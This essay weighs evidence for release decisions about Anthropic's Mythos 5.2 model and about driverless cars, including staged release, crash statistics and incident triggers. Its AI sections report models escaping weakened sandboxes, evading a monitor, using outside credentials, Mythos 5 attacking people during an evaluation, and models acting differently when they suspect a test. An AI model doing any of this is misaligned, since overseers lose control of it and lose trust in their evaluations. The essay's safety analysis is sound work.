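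For its next Mythos model, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". It said incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. In November, it released Mythos 5.2 and kept the rating at "low".

The main findings about Mythos 5.2 point in different directions:

| Finding | Mythos 5.2 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios | 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 |
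| Let a belief that it was in a test shape a choice | 43% of audit transcripts | 32% to 36% for three models |
| Considered whether it was under evaluation, in an AISI test | 96% of runs | – |
| Escaped AISI's weakest simulated sandbox without setting off an alarm | 45% of the attempts it made | Below 15% |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. The first row comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The audit figures come from Anthropic's system card, which the LessWrong writer cheema quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Both AISI figures come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The escape figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

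Anthropic's low risk rating concerns catastrophe, so it doesn't require a model that never misbehaves. The card for Mythos 5.2 updates an earlier assessment, and the August risk report gives the fullest version of the argument. In that report, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the faults it knows about are likely to do little harm. It also argues that if a fault appears only in certain contexts, monitoring and other controls will probably prevent a catastrophe.

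The sandbox results fit this argument well. The problem with Mythos 5 was that it overstepped the limits of a test, and such behaviour had fallen by more than 90% in Anthropic's sandbox test.

The controls would be less effective against hidden misalignment that affected everything the model did, and Anthropic considers them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe then. The rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists, and that claim is based partly on behavioural tests.

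Anthropic has also restricted the release. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, a version of the model with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for the Mythos version. But these safeguards are designed to stop people from misusing the model, not to stop the model from misbehaving on its own.

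Applying the first two questions shows that the rates of 3.1% and 45% don't conflict, because they measure different things. In Anthropic's test, the model had a tempting opportunity to go outside the sandbox. AISI had the model try to escape, and AISI's monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning. AISI's 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Counting those, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs (0.36 × 0.45). Mythos 5.2 may be reluctant to escape but good at it when it tries. If so, a company with a weak sandbox is relying mostly on that reluctance.

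The 96% and the 43% measure different things too. A model can wonder whether it is being tested without reaching a conclusion or changing what it does. The 43% covers only transcripts in which internal signs linked the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice.

Reported rates of misbehaviour also depend heavily on how it is defined. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then acted in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. Two companies could run the same test and publish very different rates if one counted every reach outside the sandbox and the other counted only the misaligned actions that followed.

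The 39% rate for Mythos 5 is a rough positive control for the sandbox test. It shows that the test detects a model that misbehaves openly, but not that it would detect one that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

Evaluation awareness could undermine most of the reassuring evidence at once, because that evidence comes from watching the model in tests. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI models, argues that this problem becomes harder to detect as models improve.

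A simple calculation shows how much could depend on it. Suppose the model suspects a test in a share *t* of the sandbox scenarios and never misbehaves in those. All the misbehaviour then comes from the remaining scenarios, and the rate when the model is not suspicious is

3.1% / (1 − *t*).

The rate is 5.4% if *t* is 43% and 78% if *t* is 96%. Neither value of *t* was measured in the sandbox test, and the higher one almost certainly overstates the effect, because it counts every run in which the model merely considered the question. But a result compatible with a rate of either 5% or 78% is not very reassuring.

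Suspicion could also make behaviour worse, in which case 3.1% would be too high. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. A model that believes no real people are involved may do things it would otherwise avoid. But this belief doesn't fully explain the attacks, because Mythos 5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed.

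We therefore still need to know the size and direction of suspicion's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior. As cheema points out, Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of either.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI already disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 had behaved better because of better training or because of awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic could repeat the sandbox test while suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could also compare the test with records of ordinary work inside the company, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. If training is responsible, the improvement should persist in both comparisons.

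Until someone does this, the best restrictions are ones that work even if the model is only pretending to behave well. A company can keep passwords out of the model's reach, block network access that the task doesn't need, and repair weak sandboxes. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These measures are worth using, but written rules depend on the model's cooperation, so they should not be the only protection.

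Monitoring also depends partly on the sandbox. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. However, 凤凰网 reports that AISI's monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox therefore stops some escapes and makes the rest easier to notice.

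Outside opinion does not settle whether the rating is right. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low but says such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes". METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August argument before Mythos 5.2 came out, and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that report. A low rating is plausible, especially for use inside strong sandboxes. But until Anthropic publishes the effect of suspicion on the result, the fall from 39% to 3.1% supports that rating less than it appears to.

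### How much weight bad news deserves

A bad result is often stronger evidence than a good one, just as a probe's alarms can be strong evidence even when its clean readings are weak evidence. This difference comes from the test's error rates, so there is no need for a special rule that favours bad results. If a test has many false alarms and few misses, its good results are the stronger evidence.

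Releasing an unsafe system may be far worse than delaying a safe one. A company that releases a system only when the odds that it is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower has already allowed for this difference. If the company also doubles the weight of all unfavorable evidence, it counts the difference twice.

A better reason for treating bad news differently is that both the developer and the model may have an incentive to produce good news. Developers want to launch, and a model with the goal of being released has a reason to behave well in tests and little reason to behave badly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought it was in a simulation. This seems right, because the model's belief might be an excuse, and the people on the other end in AISI's test were real.

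False alarms have a cost, however. Suppose a company prepares 1,000 small updates, of which 20 are bad. Its expert testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones:

| | Testers object | Testers don't object |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad updates | 16 | 4 |
| 980 good updates | 98 | 882 |

Of the 114 objections, 86% are false alarms. If the company blocks an update after every objection, it loses 98 good updates to stop 16 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a bad update is more than about six times as harmful as blocking a good one. An update that helps users with weapons is obviously that harmful, but one that gives a chatbot an odd tone might not be.

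The company can improve this tradeoff by investigating objections before it blocks any updates. Suppose a two-day check does a twentieth as much harm as blocking a good update and reliably identifies the bad ones. Checking all 114 flagged updates would do as much harm as blocking 5.7 good ones, and it would still stop all 16 bad ones. This would be worthwhile even if releasing a bad update did only about 40% as much harm as blocking a good one. The company should therefore investigate even vague objections and, if it confirms a failure that could cause severe harm, block the release until the failure is fixed.

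People also learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. A company can guard against this by recording how often each tester's objections turn out to be right. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. A record of what its testers thought of each would have been a small sample, but a better basis for the April decision than instinct.

A company sometimes has good reason to set aside a bad result, such as a broken test or an outdated model version. It should then apply the same reasoning to its good results. If it dismisses a failure because the model suspected it was being tested, it also has to dismiss every good result from a run in which the model had the same suspicion.

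## Releasing in stages and revising the decision

Some disagreements between sources can't be settled before release because they depend on how the system behaves with real users. In a staged release, a company gives the system to a few people, watches what happens, and widens access only if the results meet a condition it set beforehand. Gathering evidence this way exposes users to possible faults, but starting with a small group limits how many people a fault can hurt.

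The rule of three shows how much widening one stage can justify. After *n* uses without a harmful event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/*n*. If the next stage has *k* times as many uses, the expected number of harmful events in it is at most

(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*.

The number of harmful events a company risks depends on how much larger the next stage is than the last, whatever the size of the first stage. A company that follows 10,000 clean uses with 100,000 more accepts the possibility of about 30 harmful events, as does one that follows 10 million with 100 million. Thirty insulting answers might be tolerable. If the company would accept only six events, the next stage can be at most twice as large as the last, unless the company has other evidence of safety. The calculation also assumes that the next users resemble the last ones and that harm is detected before the stage ends.

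### California's permits

California law requires driverless car companies to test in stages before they deploy commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others phased in. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

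Driving 50,000 miles can expose frequent faults, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a person. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the human rate at 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in four urban areas where Waymo operates. At that rate, a human driver would average 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance of finishing the phase without a crash.

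The company therefore also has to submit a safety case. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV may bring in outside experts to evaluate it. The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if it finds that the company has tested enough to show no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, so the DMV has to use its judgement, as European authorities do.

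The DMV can also partly reverse a stage without revoking the permit, by limiting a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or by keeping its cars off the road in bad weather. This makes it easier to act on moderate evidence, because a regulator that can only shut down a service may wait too long to do so.

### What federal crash reports can show

The road-safety regulator NHTSA requires named companies to report crashes under a standing order, which it last amended in April 2025. In May 2026, it decided to keep the order in that form and sought approval to collect reports for three more years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out two deadlines for automated driving systems:

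| Deadline | Crashes to report |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or any pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |

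Companies must report allegations before they have verified them, so NHTSA gets the information while the evidence is fresh. The reports have led to action. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of the driverless car company Avride after reviewing its crash reports and video footage, according to Covington (2026). The crashes involved changing lanes and responding to vehicles or obstacles ahead.

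The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the reports can be used to find a fault but not to calculate a crash rate. IIHS asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but NHTSA refused because it regards the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and not a way to compare companies. That reason fits the order's purpose, but the gap in the data grows with each new fleet. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage. California's new rules require mileage data.

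Counting the reports can also mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was. Operators often tow a car because it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight, so towing is a poor measure of severity for these fleets. Waymo and the driverless taxi company Cruise also recorded driverless operation differently. A researcher who searched for driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 using the code Waymo used would find 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies.

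EU and UN rules also require carmakers to monitor their vehicles, but Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo's driverless service has now driven enough miles to test the safety claims behind it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, compares crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. It reports that the driverless cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was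 in collisions between vehicles at intersections. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for the driverless cars than for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues made an independent comparison in July 2026, although they relied on Waymo's mileage figures. They read the crash narratives from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

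| Study | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million | Between vehicles at intersections, with an injury | 96% (87% to 99%) |
| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million | Between vehicles at intersections, with an airbag deployment | 91% (76% to 98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | All police-reportable crashes | 68% (60% to 75%) |
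| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% (68% to 89%) |

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that rate was based on two crashes.

How much safer a system looks depends heavily on the benchmark. On its safety page, Waymo compares its San Francisco cars with a human rate of 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, and adds an estimate for injuries that nobody reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues did neither, and their region included Oakland and other nearby areas. Both comparisons favour Waymo, but a reader who saw only "90% fewer injuries" could not tell how much of that figure came from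 the benchmark.

Empty cars also reduce injuries because they have no passengers to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' driverless sample had nobody inside. Jang, comparing driverless cars with human-driven ones across companies, estimated that occupancy explains about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. This reduction in injuries benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of how well the cars drive.

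The evidence about fatal crashes is much weaker. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' comparison had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 in its 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. By the rule of three, the result is compatible with a rate 2.7 times the human one.

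Waymo has since counted 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, with 92% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark, or about three instead of 38. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it doesn't show how much the risk of death has changed, because the group combines deaths with serious injuries. By September 2026 the total had reached 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). At the human rate, that distance would produce about six fatal involvements, enough for a rough estimate of the fatal crash rate. But those miles cover many software versions, and most come from cities where Waymo has operated for years.

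A company entering a new city has almost no evidence of this kind from that city. Waymo (2026) reports that typical drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles Waymo first drove in Atlanta. The company can already show fewer injury crashes there, but 1.2 expected severe crashes are too few to show a reduction, so for those it has to argue that Atlanta resembles cities where it has more evidence.

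### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It left the permit for testing with a safety driver in place, so Cruise went back to the first stage. The DMV said its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. By the DMV's account, Cruise's staff had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and the DMV learned about the dragging from another agency.

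Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out the dragging. NHTSA separately found that Cruise's crash reports were incomplete, and the company accepted a consent order in 2024. Cruise's parent company, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

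The dragging would have justified restrictions even if Cruise had described it fully, because the car had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it and every car in the fleet ran similar software. Cruise's incomplete account was a further problem because the DMV depended on the company for most of its evidence. If a company leaves out one bad fact, the regulator has to consider that it may have left out others, so all of its clean reports become weaker evidence of safety.

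Cruise couldn't easily repair this with crash statistics either. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023, but without mileage data nobody outside the company could tell whether that was a high or low rate. A company that publishes its mileage and incidents early lets outsiders check its claims later.

The same problem arises with AI models, since developers produce most of the evidence about them. A release condition should therefore cover the developer's reporting as well as the model. If a developer discovers that it has given a regulator or an outside evaluator an incomplete account, it should have to correct the account within a fixed time and stop widening access until it has done so.

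### Stages for AI models

AI developers have no equivalent of the DMV's permits, but many releases follow a similar sequence. Each stage can answer different questions:

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the developer can learn | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and outsiders if an agent escapes | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Yes |
| Trusted testers | A few specialists | Failures that experts can find | Yes |
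| Restricted access | Vetted customers and people affected by their work | How often problems occur in ordinary use | Yes, by ending access |
| General release | The public | How the model copes with attackers and unusual users | Yes, by ending access |
| Open weights | The public, including people who remove the safeguards | Little, because most use is out of sight | No |

Internal use counts as deployment because agents can escape and harm outsiders, as they did in the summer of 2026. A developer therefore needs a safety argument before the first stage as well as the last.

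A clean record during restricted access is weak evidence about attackers, because vetted customers are mostly people who don't want to misuse the model. It is much better evidence about accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. To test the safeguards against hostile users, the developer still needs a red team that works under the settings planned for the public.

Early evidence changed later steps in two of OpenAI's releases. Tests during the internal stage of GPT-6 Astra's release confirmed that the model had Critical cyber capability, so OpenAI reserved its most dangerous skills for vetted defenders. SecureBio later found missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, which led to a corrected version before the public release. In both cases the evidence arrived in time because OpenAI had not yet given the model to everyone.

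The evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models had a clearer effect on the risk rating than on the release. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after the incident with Mythos 5, but vetting customers for Mythos 5.2 only addresses misuse by people. The sandbox and monitoring matter more for what the model does by itself.

Publishing a model's weights differs from other release stages because the developer can no longer repair or recall every copy. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. A lack of incidents while the developer's filters were in place is weak evidence of what people will do without them, so the developer should test a version that it has deliberately retrained to comply with harmful requests. If the developer would not release that version, it should not publish the weights.

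### Writing triggers in advance

A trigger is an observation that the company has agreed will lead to a particular action, such as capping use or withdrawing the model. It needs a measure, a denominator, a threshold, a person who must act and a deadline. OpenAI had no such trigger for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

It is easy to count incidents and forget to adjust for how much a system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incidents involving self-driving cars with the miles companies drove in California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically significant. A trigger based on the count alone could have stopped a fleet because it was driving more miles.

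Suppose the company with the water-utility problem releases its model to vetted customers, who hold a million conversations a week. It decides to track conversations in which the filter lets through restricted technical details that fall short of a usable attack. It will accept two per million. Chance alone will push the count above two in many weeks, so the threshold has to be higher:

| Weekly count that triggers action | Chance of a false alarm at 2 per million | Chance of catching a rise to 8 per million within a week |
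|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 81% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 69% |

These figures assume that cases occur independently, so that the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The company chooses a threshold of six cases, so it can expect a false alarm about once every 60 weeks and has a 96% chance of catching a fourfold rise within two weeks.

The company also has to know what share of cases its reviewers find. If they find only half, a true rate of eight per million would produce an average of four found cases per million, and the count would reach a threshold of six in only 21% of weeks. Lowering the threshold to four raises that to 57%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The company can estimate the share by planting known cases among the conversations that reviewers check. It must recalculate the threshold when use grows, because at two million conversations a week an acceptable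 model would reach six cases in 21% of weeks.

The full trigger might read:

- **Measure:** confirmed conversations in which the filter let through restricted details.
- **Denominator:** all conversations that week, about one million.
- **Threshold:** six.
- **Who acts:** the safety engineer on duty, without asking management first.
- **How fast:** the engineer tightens the filter and stops admitting customers within four hours. A review follows within three days.
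- **Return:** access widens again only after someone other than the engineer who made the fix has tested it.

Usable help with an attack should have its own trigger, set off by a single confirmed case. The company would suspend the affected feature and then investigate.

Deadlines should depend on how quickly harm can spread. Under California's rules for driverless cars, a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave an area that emergency officials have closed. It must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, but it has 72 hours to respond to a police notice about a traffic violation. AI companies could also set separate deadlines for urgent action and explanation, since an engineer can switch off a tool long before anyone understands why it failed.

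### When earlier evidence expires

Evidence about a system applies to the version, tools and users it was gathered with. California's rules for self-driving cars require a company to get a modified permit for seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. The modification brings new requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. Even a change that looks minor, such as adding weekends, can matter because a car that has driven only on weekdays may never have encountered a Saturday-night crowd.

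An AI developer can make a similar list by asking which claims in its safety case depend on what has changed:

| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | Evidence that probably still does |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Behavioural tests, red-teaming, and probes fitted to the old model's internal activity | Audit of the company's processes |
| New tools, such as a web browser | Tests of what harm the model can do, and its record in use | Tests of knowledge alone |
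| New user group | Incident rates among the old users | Red-teaming that already imitated the new group |
| New attack published online | Claims that the safeguards hold | Measurements of the model's unfiltered abilities |

Repeating every test after every small update would be expensive, and most updates probably do no harm. But the old version's good record can't rule out a fault that the update introduced. Suppose engineers think that a routine update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. Even a billion clean conversations with the old version would leave that chance at 2%. A quick set of tests that catches 90% of such faults, with no false alarms, would lower it to about 0.2% for an update that passes. But if the company updates the model every week, the chance that at least one faulty update gets through in a year is still about 10%, so it makes sense to release updates in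 stages too and keep the previous version ready to restore.

The evidence can also go out of date even if the company changes nothing. The novices who got little help from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial might get more with practice. A safety case should have a review date as well as a list of changes that reopen it.

### The objection that this is testing on the public

Staged release gathers evidence from its effects on people, many of whom have not agreed to this. Pedestrians are exposed to a driverless taxi without choosing to be, unlike its passengers. Similarly, people whose water supply depends on a badly protected control system have no say in whether an AI company widens access to its model.

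The usual reply is that some risks appear only in use, so the evidence can never be complete before release. Testers could not easily have staged every way that children behave around a school bus, and no set of prepared questions reproduces what hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot. Withholding a system can also harm people. Waymo estimates that its cars had 544 fewer injury crashes up to the end of 2025 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If that is roughly right, banning public use until the evidence was complete would have led to more injuries.

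This reply is strong for Waymo, but partly because the results turned out well. Cruise was also releasing in stages when its taxi dragged a woman. The reply also doesn't justify exposing the public to a problem that the company could have found privately, as OpenAI could have with GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Exposing the public to risk is easier to justify when the company has already used the safer sources of evidence, the possible harm is limited, and the people at risk are likely to benefit. Those people should also be able to get compensation if they are harmed. California requires self-driving car companies to show that they can pay for damage their cars cause, for example through insurance. The developer of an AI model that could help with weapons would find these conditions much harder to meet, since the people at risk could be anywhere and the damage could exceed what the developer could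 pay.

### Rare and irreversible harm

Staging protects people well against frequent, visible and repairable faults, but it does little against a catastrophe that might happen once. Under the formula for widening a release, a company that will accept at most a 1% chance of a catastrophe in the next stage must keep 3*k* at or below 0.01, so *k* can be at most about 0.0033. A million conversations without a catastrophe would justify only about 3,300 more. By that standard, data from use will never support a large release, however slowly the company widens access.

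A staged release can miss harms that take a long time to appear. Somebody who gets the model's help with a biological weapon might need months to build it, and by then the model could have passed every stage with a clean record. Small stages may also attract few attackers, so they may not reveal the attacks that many people would find and share after a general release. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being closely watched could pass the early stages for the same reason that it passes tests.

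Less severe events can give some warning of a catastrophe. A company can count blocked requests for help with weapons, or attempts by an agent to get around its restrictions, and both happen far more often than catastrophes. But a low count is reassuring only if such events would probably precede a catastrophe, and the company has to argue for that separately.

Releasing a model in stages can give other people time to prepare. If defenders get a model with strong hacking skills before the public does, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their systems. The delay helps only if they finish the repairs before attackers get a comparable model, so the company should track how many flaws have been fixed as well as how many weeks have passed. If nobody can repair a danger this way, the company needs evidence before the first stage from capability tests, security against theft, and safeguards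 that work even if the model or its users are hostile.
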